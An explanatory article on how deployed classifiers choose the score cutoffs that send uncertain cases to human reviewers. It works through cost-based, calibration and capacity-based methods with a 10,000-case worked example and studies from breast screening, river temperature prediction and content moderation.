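# How Deferral Thresholds Are Set: When Deployed Classifiers Hand Cases to People

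## How two cutoffs divide cases between a classifier and people

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Hospitals use classifiers to look for cancer in mammograms, lenders use them to predict which borrowers will default, and social media platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. Often the organisation lets the program decide the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones to a person. This handover is called deferral, and the number that triggers it is called a deferral threshold. The threshold determines how much work people have to do and which mistakes no person checks.

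Most classifiers give each case a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the chance that the case is positive. A positive case has what the classifier looks for, such as cancer in a mammogram, a future default on a loan or a rule violation in a post. Someone then chooses two cutoffs that determine what happens at each score. Below the lower cutoff, the system clears the case without human review, so the mammogram counts as normal, the loan goes through or the post stays up. Above the upper cutoff, the system recalls the woman for more tests, declines the loan or removes the post, also without human review. Scores between the cutoffs form the deferral band, where a radiologist, an underwriter (the lender's employee who assesses applications) or a moderator decides.

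The two cutoffs serve different purposes, so they need not be equally far from the middle. Doctors who work with test scores call the band between them the gray zone. *Early identification of bleeding in trauma patients*, a study of scores that predict severe bleeding, set each end of that zone for a different reason. It set the upper cutoff so that 90% of patients without severe bleeding score below it, because a patient above it might get an expensive treatment with serious side effects. It set the lower cutoff so that 95% of patients with severe bleeding score above it. Up to half of the patients without severe bleeding can also score above a cutoff that low, which is tolerable if the treatment is cheap and safe.

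A cutoff is hard to interpret unless the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed frequency: of all the cases that score 0.20, about 20% turn out to be positive. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, define this formally as P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, where h(X) is a case's score and Y is 1 if the case is positive. They also point out that a classifier can predict well and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might rank cases in nearly the right order but give a score of 0.99 to cases that are positive only 80% of the time. A perfectly calibrated classifier can also be useless. If 10% of all cases are positive and it gives every case a score of 0.10, no cutoff can separate the positive cases from the rest.

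### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a classifier with perfectly calibrated scores has processed 10,000 cases and, to keep the arithmetic easy, that only six different scores occur.

| Score | Cases | Positive cases | Negative cases | Outcome with cutoffs at 0.10 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,000 | 60 | 5,940 | Cleared |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | Cleared |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | Deferred |
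| 0.50 | 500 | 250 | 250 | Deferred |
| 0.80 | 300 | 240 | 60 | Deferred |
| 0.98 | 200 | 196 | 4 | Acted on |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,046 | 8,954 | |

With the lower cutoff at 0.10 and the upper at 0.90, the system clears 8,000 cases, acts against 200 and sends 1,800 to reviewers. Its coverage, the share of cases it decides alone, is 8,200 out of 10,000, or 82%. The deferral rate is the other 18%.

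Of those 8,200 cases, the system automatically clears 8,000 and flags and acts against the other 200. The cleared cases include 160 positives, so the false omission rate (the share of automatically cleared cases that are positive) is 160 out of 8,000, or 2.0%. The flagged cases include 4 negatives, so the positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are positive) is 196 out of 200, or 98%. Selective risk, the share of all automatic decisions that are wrong, is 164 out of 8,200, or 2.0%.

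The system misses forty positive cases for each negative case it wrongly acts against, so its errors are less even than the repeated twos suggest. The false omission rate also makes the misses look small because it divides them by all the cases the system cleared. The 160 missed cases are 2% of those cleared cases but 15% of all positive cases. Both figures are correct, and a vendor could quote the first while a patient group quotes the second.

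Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, gives the general two-cutoff rule and notes that it becomes an ordinary classifier when the cutoffs are equal. With both cutoffs at 0.40, the system decides all 10,000 cases, missing 360 positives and wrongly acting against 314 negatives, for a total of 674 errors. With cutoffs at 0.10 and 0.90, the system makes 510 fewer errors, but reviewers may still make mistakes on the cases it hands to them.

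Widening the band further reduces automatic error but sends more cases to reviewers. If the lower cutoff drops from 0.10 to 0.03, the system clears only the 6,000 cases scored at 0.01, and the false omission rate halves to 1.0%. Reviewers then see 3,800 cases instead of 1,800, and find one more positive for every twenty extra cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe this trade-off in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* with a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves.

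Evidence from real mammograms suggests that a classifier not good enough to work alone can still be useful if radiologists decide the cases in the band between two thresholds. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) ran one model on past German screening exams. With a single threshold and no radiologist, on exams from two outside sites, the model found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and correctly passed fewer of the normal exams. With two thresholds, and the radiologist's recorded decision for everything in between, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly passed 1.0 point more of the normal exams. The simulation assumed that the radiologist would accept every confident classification, but in the intended product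 a score above the upper threshold triggers a warning to the radiologist, not an automatic recall. The data also left out cancers that screening had missed, and Vara, the company behind the model, paid for the study.

The arithmetic in the table depends heavily on calibration, and the standard check can miss poor calibration among the cases that are acted on automatically. Expected calibration error groups cases by score, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. Strong and colleagues object that, when most cases are negative, the large low-scoring groups dominate this average. If only 80% of the 200 cases at 0.98 were positive and every other row were exact, the expected calibration error would be 0.0036, which looks excellent, but the number of wrongful automatic actions would rise from 4 to 40.

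### One cutoff, or none

Many systems have only one cutoff. They clear cases with low scores and send the rest to people, so the program never acts against anyone by itself. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* shows how much depends on where that cutoff is set. It used 122,969 exams from the Norwegian screening programme, which an AI system had scored from 1 to 10. Two radiologists had read every exam and found cancer in 0.61% of them. Clearing scores 1 to 5 automatically would have halved the reading and left detection at 0.60%. Clearing scores 1 to 9 would have cut detection to 0.53%, or roughly a hundred fewer cancers. A prospective study has since tried such a system on women attending screening. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that radiologists read only about a third of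 the exams, and that detection and recalls each rose by about 15%.

Other systems use the score without letting the machine decide anything. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a Swedish trial in which one radiologist read each low-risk exam and two read each high-risk exam. A score can also reorder a queue, so that a person sees the most suspicious cases first but still decides all of them. Such systems have zero coverage and, in the sense used here, zero automatic error, although a case at the back of a long queue may wait so long that the effect is almost the same as if the machine had dismissed it.

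### The reject option

The idea of a machine that leaves some cases undecided is older than most of machine learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which worn printing and electrical noise can corrupt. Chow used statistical decision theory to solve the problem twice, once by minimising the expected cost of the system's decisions and once by minimising errors for a given rejection rate. "Rejection" here means that the machine gives no reading for a character. One reason to prefer the word "deferral" is that "rejection" can also mean turning down a loan application.

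Chow's second paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave a general relation between the two rates and showed that the error rate can be derived from how the rejection rate changes as the threshold moves. The table uses the same principle, since calibrated scores are enough to calculate the expected number of errors without knowing which cases are positive. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi observe in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) that most later research followed the first of Chow's approaches and put a fixed cost on each rejection. They argue that a cap on the rejection rate fits better when nobody can set that cost and the bottleneck is how fast someone can process the rejected cases.

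### Uncertainty bands and learned deferral

With two cutoffs, a case goes to a person when its score falls between them, because a middling score is taken as a sign of doubt. This works for ambiguous cases, where positives and negatives look alike. It can fail for novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor has broken or the population has changed. The classifier may still give such a case a score of 0.01, and the system would then clear it without human review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats novelty as a separate reason to withhold a prediction.

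An uncertainty band uses a second number that measures how uncertain each score is, and defers the case when that number is high. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release, describes a Dutch example. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center, who worked on the study, explains that the probability of malignancy is not always a good guide to certainty because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. The researchers chose their thresholds on half of 41,469 past exams and tested them on the other half. The system classed 38% of exams as certain and decided those on its own, with recall and detection rates close to those of two radiologists. A 67-year-old woman with cancer had a score of 40, too low for a recall, but the uncertainty measure would have sent her exam to radiologists, who had in fact recalled her. A 52-year-old woman with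 cancer had a score of 30, which the system counted as certain, so the AI would have missed her cancer.

How much deferring by uncertainty differs from using a score band depends on the measure of uncertainty. The best measure in the Dutch study was the entropy of the average malignancy score for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when a probability is near one half and falls to zero at both ends, so deferring high-entropy cases is fairly similar to using a score band. More elaborate measures are not always better. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest class score with dropout, a method that runs each case several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The two measures performed almost identically on two sets of small images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with 40% of images deferred, the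 error rate on the rest was 10% using the class score and more than 20% using dropout. They explain that the class score can work because a deferral measure only has to rank cases correctly and need not be a true probability. An overconfident score can therefore still pick out the right cases to defer, provided that someone sets the cutoff by checking actual errors.

Unlike either kind of band, learned deferral takes account of the person who receives the case. It adds a second model that predicts, case by case, whether the person or the machine will do better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), and states the ideal rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*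 (2026) shows exactly how this relates to Chow's reject option. Deleting the term for the expert's errors from the training objective leaves the reject option, with a fixed penalty for each handover and no model of what happens afterwards.

In the table, the classifier's best guess for the 300 cases at 0.80 is "positive", which is right 80% of the time. A band from 0.10 to 0.90 defers all of these cases, but learned deferral leaves them with the classifier if reviewers are right on only 75% of such cases. Learned deferral might also defer some cases at 0.05, where the classifier is right 95% of the time, because reviewers have information that the classifier lacks and are right even more often. The deferred cases then no longer form a single band of scores.

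This approach requires data on the reviewers' own decisions in cases with known answers, including cases that the machine would normally keep. Mou and colleagues point out that once the system is running, it provides data on whether the expert was right only for the cases it defers. Their experiments used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) tried four designs for the second model, one of which explicitly predicts whether the expert will be correct.

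*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals for a classifier that defers without a model of the reviewer: minimising total loss when each deferral carries a fixed penalty, maximising coverage under a limit on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. The paper proves that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to decide alone when the expected loss on a case is below a threshold and defer when it is above. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. An organisation that settles on cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90 for the 10,000 cases has therefore accepted 1,800 reviews, a 2.0% rate of automatic error and some implied penalty for a missed positive case, even if its managers discussed only one of these. Choosing any pair of cutoffs means deciding, deliberately or not, how serious each kind of error is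 compared with a review, how many cases people can review, and how much error the organisation will tolerate in decisions that no person sees.

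## Setting the cutoffs from the costs of errors and review

The oldest way to choose the cutoffs is to assign a cost to each kind of error and to each review, then handle each case in the way that costs least on average. Chow's rule, the simplest version, assigns a cost of 1 to any error and a smaller cost, c, to passing a case to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which defers a case when p, the probability that the case is positive, lies between c and 1 − c.

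This is because a system that decides a case alone is wrong with probability p if it clears the case and 1 − p if it acts against it. Deferring is better when the smaller of these probabilities is greater than c. With c = 0.10, the band runs from 0.10 to 0.90, which are the cutoffs in the 10,000-case table. They suit an organisation that thinks all errors are equally bad and would do ten reviews to prevent one. The band disappears once c reaches 0.5, because the smaller of p and 1 − p is never greater than 0.5.

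### Unequal costs

Errors are rarely equally bad. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than recalling a healthy woman for another test. So let a miss cost M, a false alarm F and a review r, and assume for now that reviewers never err and that there are enough of them. For a case with score p, the expected costs are:

- pM to clear it
- (1 − p)F to act against it
- r to review it

Reviewing is cheaper than clearing when pM is greater than r, and cheaper than acting when (1 − p)F is greater than r. Solving each for p gives the two cutoffs:

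lower cutoff = r/M

upper cutoff = 1 − r/F

Each cutoff depends on only one kind of error. If the cost of a miss doubles, the lower cutoff halves and the upper one stays the same. The three costs can be in any unit, as long as they all use the same one.

Suppose M = 50, F = 20 and r = 2, so that the cutoffs are 0.04 and 0.90. In the 10,000-case table, the system clears the 6,000 cases scored 0.01 and misses 60 positives, at a cost of 3,000. Reviewers take 3,800 cases, which costs 7,600. The system acts against the 200 cases scored 0.98 and is wrong about four of them, which costs 80. The total is 10,680. Keeping the lower cutoff at 0.10 would cost 1,000 more, because the system would also clear the 2,000 cases scored 0.05. Missing the 100 positives among them would cost 5,000, while reviewing all 2,000 costs 4,000.

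Without reviewers, the best single cutoff is the score at which clearing a case and acting on it cost the same. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives this score as F/(M + F), which is similar to a lender's break-even default rate. Here it is 0.286, which splits the table's cases just as the single cutoff of 0.40 did. At these costs, the 360 misses and 314 false alarms come to 24,280, compared with 20,000 for reviewing every case.

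A review band is worth having only if a review costs less than the classifier's highest expected cost of deciding a case alone. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the condition as r < MF/(M + F). With these costs, the limit is 14.3, which is the expected cost of deciding alone at a score of 0.286.

The result also depends on what counts as a cost. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tested seven sets of costs on a diabetes classifier, and four of them left no deferral band. In those four, the reward for a correct automatic decision was at least as large as the penalty for the matching error, while a deferred case earned nothing, so deferring meant giving up a likely reward. If the reviewer's correct decisions had earned the same rewards, Hu's condition would have allowed a band in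 all seven.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, applied the method to a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.01 and 0.67. These costs were illustrative, and the simulated expert was always right. Over 1,208 test days, the best fully automatic policy cost 0.596 per day and reviewing every day cost 1. Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's own probabilities, reviewed 31% of days and cost 0.416. Yu and colleagues also tested deferring with a separate model that predicts the classifier's errors, which cost slightly more than full automation (0.275 against 0.268) when they lowered the cost of a miss to 5.

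One pair of cutoffs may not suit every decision an organisation automates. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this point about software that reads the fields of financial documents. Fields differ in how much harm an error does and in how well people check them, so a single confidence threshold is generally not best for all of them.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

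Reviewers do err, and their errors cost as much as the machine's. Let a be a reviewer's sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the reviewer recognises, and let b be the specificity, the share of negative cases that the reviewer correctly clears. The expected cost of a review is then

r + p(1 − a)M + (1 − p)(1 − b)F

The second term is the cost of the reviewer's misses and the third is the cost of the reviewer's false alarms. Setting this total equal to pM gives the new lower cutoff, and setting it equal to (1 − p)F gives the new upper one:

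lower cutoff = (r + (1 − b)F) / (aM + (1 − b)F)

upper cutoff = (bF − r) / ((1 − a)M + bF)

When a = 1 and b = 1, these formulas reduce to r/M and 1 − r/F. With a = 0.90, b = 0.95 and the costs unchanged, the lower cutoff rises from 0.04 to 0.065 and the upper one falls from 0.90 to 0.708. Only the 1,500 cases scored 0.20 or 0.50 still go to reviewers.

| Policy | Reviews | Total cost if reviewers never err | Total cost if a = 0.90 and b = 0.95 |
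|---|---|---|---|
| No review, one cutoff at 0.286 | 0 | 24,280 | 24,280 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 20,000 | 34,184 |
| Band from 0.04 to 0.90 | 3,800 | 10,680 | 17,640 |
| Band from 0.065 to 0.708 | 1,500 | 12,280 | 15,580 |

Reviewing everything was better than reviewing nothing when reviewers were perfect, but it is much worse now that they make mistakes. The 300 cases scored 0.80 help explain why the band shrinks. Acting against all of them wrongs 60 people, at a cost of 1,200. Sending them to reviewers costs 600, and the reviewers miss 24 of the 240 positives, which costs another 1,200 before counting their false alarms. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time on both kinds of case, the band would shrink to the 1,000 cases scored 0.20, and each review would save only 0.2.

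The break-even point is simpler for accuracy. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to a person raises overall accuracy only if the person is more accurate on those cases than the classifier. The classifier was right on 93% of the river days that their error-predicting model deferred, so a reviewer had to be right on more than 93% of them to raise overall accuracy. In simulations, reviewers who were 90% accurate lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%.

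Konuk, Welch and colleagues found a similar pattern with real doctors in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. Using ultrasound images of ovarian tumours that 66 doctors had assessed, they simulated a system that refers its least certain cases to a doctor. Results improved as the system referred more cases, up to a point, and then got worse. The best share to refer was higher for hospitals that the model had not seen in training, so an organisation can't simply copy another's band.

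### Testing and treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer describe a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat immediately, or test first and use the result to decide. The doctor should test only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

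Five years earlier, the same two physicians had described a single threshold for cases where no test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that an imperfect test splits that threshold in two. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives the formulas, which match the ones above term by term. The test replaces the reviewer, and its cost and possible harm replace r. M becomes the benefit of treating a sick patient, and F becomes the harm of treating a healthy one.

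Another flaw in the medical formulas, which probably carries over to deferral, is that they treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Many tests return a number, and a doctor can require a higher number before treating a patient who was unlikely to be ill. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing. Reviewers who see the score can likewise require stronger evidence before acting on a low-scoring case. If they do this well, the formulas with fixed a and b make the band too narrow.

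### Where the costs come from

Health economists usually convert everything to money. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, and then set a price per QALY. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* used £20,000 per QALY to compare ways of adding AI to the UK's breast screening programme. Keeping both human readers and adding AI gained the most health, 0.00023 QALYs per woman. That gain was worth £4.60 at this price but cost an extra £72.79. Replacing both readers with AI saved £160 per woman and had the highest net benefit.

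An organisation could put a monetary value on its own errors the same way. If a woman lost half a QALY because of a missed cancer, M would be £10,000 before any treatment costs. If reading an exam cost £10, the lower cutoff would be 0.001.

These figures depend on whose budget the analyst counts. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* includes a scenario in which an outside company reads the mammograms that still need a human reader. In that scenario, screening cost €31,752 more than ordinary screening with two radiologists, but saved €28,120 once the model included cancer treatment costs.

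Another approach is to ask people how many exams they would read to find one more cancer. If they say 25, then M is 25 times r, and the lower cutoff is 1/25, or 0.04. Similarly, if they would do 10 reviews to prevent one wrongful action, the upper cutoff is 0.90. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tested a related method, in which clinicians weigh the harms intuitively. It notes that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when the disease is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. Answers differ between people, though. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the treatment threshold varies with the weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to each risk, and researchers have not agreed on how best to determine it.

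Decision curves let an analyst compare options without settling on one cutoff. The method, which Böttcher and Felder credit to Vickers and Elkin, scores a classifier by its net benefit at a cutoff t. Net benefit is the share of all cases that are true positives, minus t/(1 − t) times the share that are false positives. At the no-review cutoff of 0.286, the multiplier is 0.4, because a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 50. The system in the table finds 686 positives with 314 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.0686 − 0.4 × 0.0314, or 0.056. This is equivalent to finding 560 positives among the 10,000 cases with no false alarms. The analyst repeats the calculation for every plausible t and checks whether one option is best throughout.

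A similar check works for two cutoffs. With perfect reviewers and r = 2, deferring the same 3,800 cases gives the lowest total cost for any M from 40 to 200 and any F from 10 to 100. Two managers who disagree about whether a miss costs 50 or 150 can therefore agree on which cases to defer. The range is this wide partly because the table has only six scores. Even with finer scores, small errors in the estimated costs add little to the total, because the options on either side of a cutoff cost the same at the cutoff and almost the same near it.

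### Where the method fails

The formulas work only with calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Suppose 5% of the 6,000 cases scored 0.01 are positive. The system clears all 6,000 and the misses cost 15,000, whereas reviewing the cases would have cost 12,000. If 3% were positive, clearing them all would still be the right choice, although the misses would cost three times what the organisation expected. Calibration errors change a decision only when they put a case on the wrong side of a cutoff.

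When Yu and colleagues made a classifier deliberately overconfident, Chow's rule cost 1.478 per day, more than reviewing all the days. A model they trained on days with known answers to predict the classifier's errors lowered the cost to 0.566. Across twelve other classifiers, the simpler method of recalibrating confidence separately for each predicted class did about as well as that model.

Common performance measures can miss the problem. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers with identical accuracy and ranking performance. One gives a negative case a score of 0.7, and the other gives the equivalent case 0.8. With an upper cutoff of 0.708, only the first case would go to a reviewer.

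Calibration is hardest to check when misses are very costly, because the lower cutoff is then close to zero, where positive cases are rare. The river study needed accurate estimates around 0.01 and had 1,195 days of data to learn them from, which the paper describes as too few. Tortorella avoids relying on calibration by choosing cutoffs from the true and false positive rates observed on labelled cases. This method still requires enough labelled cases and an estimate of how common positives are.

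Cutoffs can also go wrong when someone outside the organisation bears the harm. Suppose a false alarm costs 20, but 15 of that falls on the person wrongly declined or removed, and the organisation counts only its own 5. With perfect reviewers, its upper cutoff falls from 0.90 to 0.60, so the system now acts automatically on the 300 cases scored 0.80. The organisation saves 600 on reviews and pays 300 for 60 more false alarms, while the people affected bear another 900. This leaves the organisation 300 better off and everyone together 600 worse off, yet an auditor checking the arithmetic would find no mistake.

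Often, though, nobody will state the costs. Guan notes that they are hard to estimate, differ between the two kinds of error and can change over time. Franc and colleagues add that the costs of errors and reviews may be measured in different units, such as years of life and hours of work. A hospital may also be reluctant to write down a cost for a missed cancer.

Some researchers have looked for rules that need no stated costs. In *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) choose thresholds so that the classifier would have done no better than chance on the cases it defers. Applied to the 10,000-case table, this rule would defer only the 500 cases scored 0.50.

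### Reading the costs back from a cutoff

The usual reply is that refusing to state the costs doesn't remove them, since any pair of cutoffs is the cheapest choice for some set of costs. With perfect reviewers, the formulas run backwards:

M = r / lower cutoff

F = r / (1 − upper cutoff)

M/F = (1 − upper cutoff) / lower cutoff

Cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90 imply that a miss and a false alarm each cost as much as ten reviews. A screening programme that picked these numbers because they looked cautious would be treating a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary recall. Deferring only the 500 cases scored 0.50 implies that a miss costs as much as two to five reviews, which few hospitals would accept if told. For a system with one cutoff and no reviewers, M/F is (1 − t)/t, so a cutoff of 0.10 implies that a miss costs as much as nine false alarms.

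The same reasoning applies to published comparisons. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, having one radiologist and AI read every exam saved €8,439 in screening costs and gained 8.8 QALYs compared with having two radiologists. Leaving the lower-risk exams to AI alone saved €29,376 and gained 5.2 QALYs. Choosing the second option for its lower screening costs would mean giving up 3.6 QALYs to save about €20,900 more, which values a QALY at no more than about €5,800.

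The implied costs are uncertain because many different sets of costs lead to the same band. For example, a high lower cutoff might mean that the organisation cares little about misses, or that it finds reviews of negative cases especially expensive. Hu's full model has six costs, three for the possible outcomes of a positive case and three for those of a negative case, but Hu proves that at most two independent quantities determine the cutoffs.

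The implied costs also depend on how accurate managers believe reviewers are. If managers chose 0.10 and 0.90 believing that reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the implied cost of a miss is 31 reviews and that of a false alarm is 40, instead of ten each. If they chose the cutoffs only because they lacked the staff to review more cases, the implied costs reflect the shortage and may be a poor guide to how bad anyone thinks a miss is.

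## Setting the cutoffs from the number of cases people can review

Often the number of reviewers is set first, and the cutoffs have to fit it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. At that ratio almost every decision has to be automatic, however useful a review would be, and the practical problem is choosing the few cases that people should see.

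Researchers call this bounded abstention, where "abstention" means deferral. Shekhar and colleagues minimise R(g) subject to P(g(X) = defer) ≤ δ. Here g is the rule that clears, acts on or defers each case, R(g) is the probability that g decides a case automatically and gets it wrong, and δ is the share of cases that people can review. Deferrals within this limit carry no penalty.

The solution is to rank cases by how much a review would help, then defer from the top of the list until the reviewers' time runs out. Shekhar and colleagues count both kinds of error equally, so cases with scores closest to 0.5 come first. When the errors have different costs, the ranking should use the expected cost that a review prevents. With perfect reviewers, this is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. The table below ranks the 10,000 cases this way, with a miss costing M = 50 and a false alarm costing F = 20.

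| Score | Cases | Decision without a reviewer | Cost prevented per review | Reviews needed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,000 | Clear | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 500 | Act | 10 | 1,500 |
| 0.80 | 300 | Act | 4 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | Clear | 2.5 | 3,800 |
| 0.01 | 6,000 | Clear | 0.5 | 9,800 |
| 0.98 | 200 | Act | 0.4 | 10,000 |

With room for 1,500 reviews, people get the cases scored 0.20 and 0.50, and the system decides the rest.

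The groups fit the limit exactly here, but they often won't. If both errors are equally bad, the 500 cases at 0.50 come first, and then the 1,300 cases at 0.20 and 0.80 tie for the remaining 1,000 places. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the best rule may then have to choose among tied cases at random, which gives each a 77% chance of review. Ties are common in systems that score from 1 to 10 and rare when scores have many decimals.

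With this method, an organisation can check the deferral rate without knowing which cases are positive. It only has to run the classifier on past cases and count how many scores fall in the band. Shekhar and colleagues add a safety margin so that the true rate almost certainly stays under the limit. Their formula is very conservative, giving a margin of 28 percentage points with 10,000 past cases and still 3 points with a million.

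### The shadow price of a review

Franc and colleagues proved that a limit on reviews leads to the same kind of rule as a fixed price per review. In the table, any price between 4 and 10 would send exactly the cases scored 0.20 and 0.50 to people. Below 4, the cases scored 0.80 would also be worth reviewing, and above 10, no cases would be. The organisation is therefore acting as if a review cost between 4 and 10, although the stated cost is 2. Economists call this implied price a shadow price.

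A manager can use the shadow price to work out what more staff would be worth. The next 300 reviews would each prevent 4 units of expected cost, and the 2,000 after that would each prevent 2.5. If extra reviews also cost 2 each, the manager should hire enough people for all 2,300, which would cut the total cost from 12,280 to 10,680. If more reviews are possible only through overtime at 3 each, only the first 300 are worth adding. Cutting staff needs a separate calculation, because each lost review would save 2 units but let through 10 units of expected error.

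The current reviews prevent an average of 10 units each, but the next one would prevent only 4, so a manager who looks at the average could easily overestimate the value of adding reviews. The best number of reviews also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a cost of 2 per review, the same 1,500 reviews are already the best number, so hiring more people of the same ability would gain nothing.

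### What happens when cases have to wait

A limit of 1,500 reviews says nothing about when the cases arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the team works like one very fast reviewer. The average time between a case's arrival and its decision, in hours, is then

1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

If the team can review 100 cases an hour and 90 arrive each hour, a case takes an average of 6 minutes from arrival to the end of its review. The average rises to 12 minutes with 95 arrivals an hour and to an hour with 99. With 100, the queue has no stable average and tends to keep growing, because the team can't make up the time it spent idle when the queue was empty.

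Suppose a platform receives 500 posts an hour and the cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.90 defer 18% of them. Its moderators get 90 posts an hour and decide them in 6 minutes on average. If traffic rises by 10%, they get 99 an hour and the average rises to an hour. If it rises by 12%, they get more than they can handle and the backlog keeps growing. A band that uses all of the reviewers' time on an average day will therefore defer more cases than they can review on a busy day.

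When more cases are deferred than people can review, an organisation can respond in three ways. It can keep the cutoffs fixed and let cases wait, which treats cases with the same score alike but lets the delay grow. It can set a quota, reviewing the 1,500 cases most worth reviewing each day and automating the rest. Or it can move the cutoffs as the backlog changes.

A quota protects reviewers from overload, but it works properly only if cases can wait until the end of the day to be ranked. If the system fills places in order of arrival, the places may run out by lunchtime. The cutoffs also depend on which other cases arrive that day. On a day with 20,000 cases of the same mix, the 1,500 places cover only half of the cases scored 0.20 or 0.50.

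*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of this kind to compare alarm systems for hospital patients. Its measure counts only the operating points at which staff can handle the number of alarms and enough of the alarms are real. In a survey cited in the paper, the median critical care physician in South Korean hospitals wanted at least 28.5% of alarms to be real. If every flagged case in the 10,000-case table went to a person, that minimum would allow alarms on the 2,000 cases scored 0.20 or more, of which 44% are positive. Adding the cases scored 0.05 would lower the positive share to 25%, so the minimum would rule them out however many staff were free.

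In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system that sends a case to a person when the expected cost of an automatic error is at least the direct cost of a review plus the cost of lengthening the queue by one case. They prove that this queue cost never falls as the queue grows, so the band should narrow when reviewers are busy and widen when they are free. With the costs used here, an empty queue might put the total cost of a review near 2 and the band at 0.04 to 0.90. If a backlog raised that cost to 8, the band would shrink to 0.16 to 0.60.

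They also consider what to do when the classifier becomes less reliable. More cases then deserve a review, but if the problem persists, more cases will also need review later, which makes each place in the queue more valuable. They prove that the band should widen if the extra risk outweighs the extra congestion, which they think is typical where a missed positive does far more harm than a delay.

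The drawback of moving cutoffs is that identical cases get different treatment. A post scored 0.80 goes to a moderator when the price of a review is 3, but comes down automatically when it is 5. One in five of these posts breaks no rule, so whether a harmless post stays up can depend on how busy the moderators were. To explain such a decision later, the platform would need a record of the cutoffs in force at the time. Quotas create the same problem between quiet and busy days. Fixed cutoffs avoid it, but one post may wait six minutes for a decision and another an hour, which is also unequal treatment.

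### Deferral with a backlog

Lykouris and Weng tested a backlog-based rule in a model of content moderation. When a post arrives, the system immediately leaves it up or takes it down, and separately decides whether to put it in the review queue. A moderator who reaches the post sees how harmful it really is and reverses the decision if it was wrong. Until then, a wrong decision does damage in every period in which people would view the post.

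Two criticisms of fixed cutoffs on expected harm are that they can't respond to changes in traffic and staffing, and that an average can hide a lot of variation. A type of post that is harmless on average may include some very harmful posts, so it can deserve review more than a type that is always borderline.

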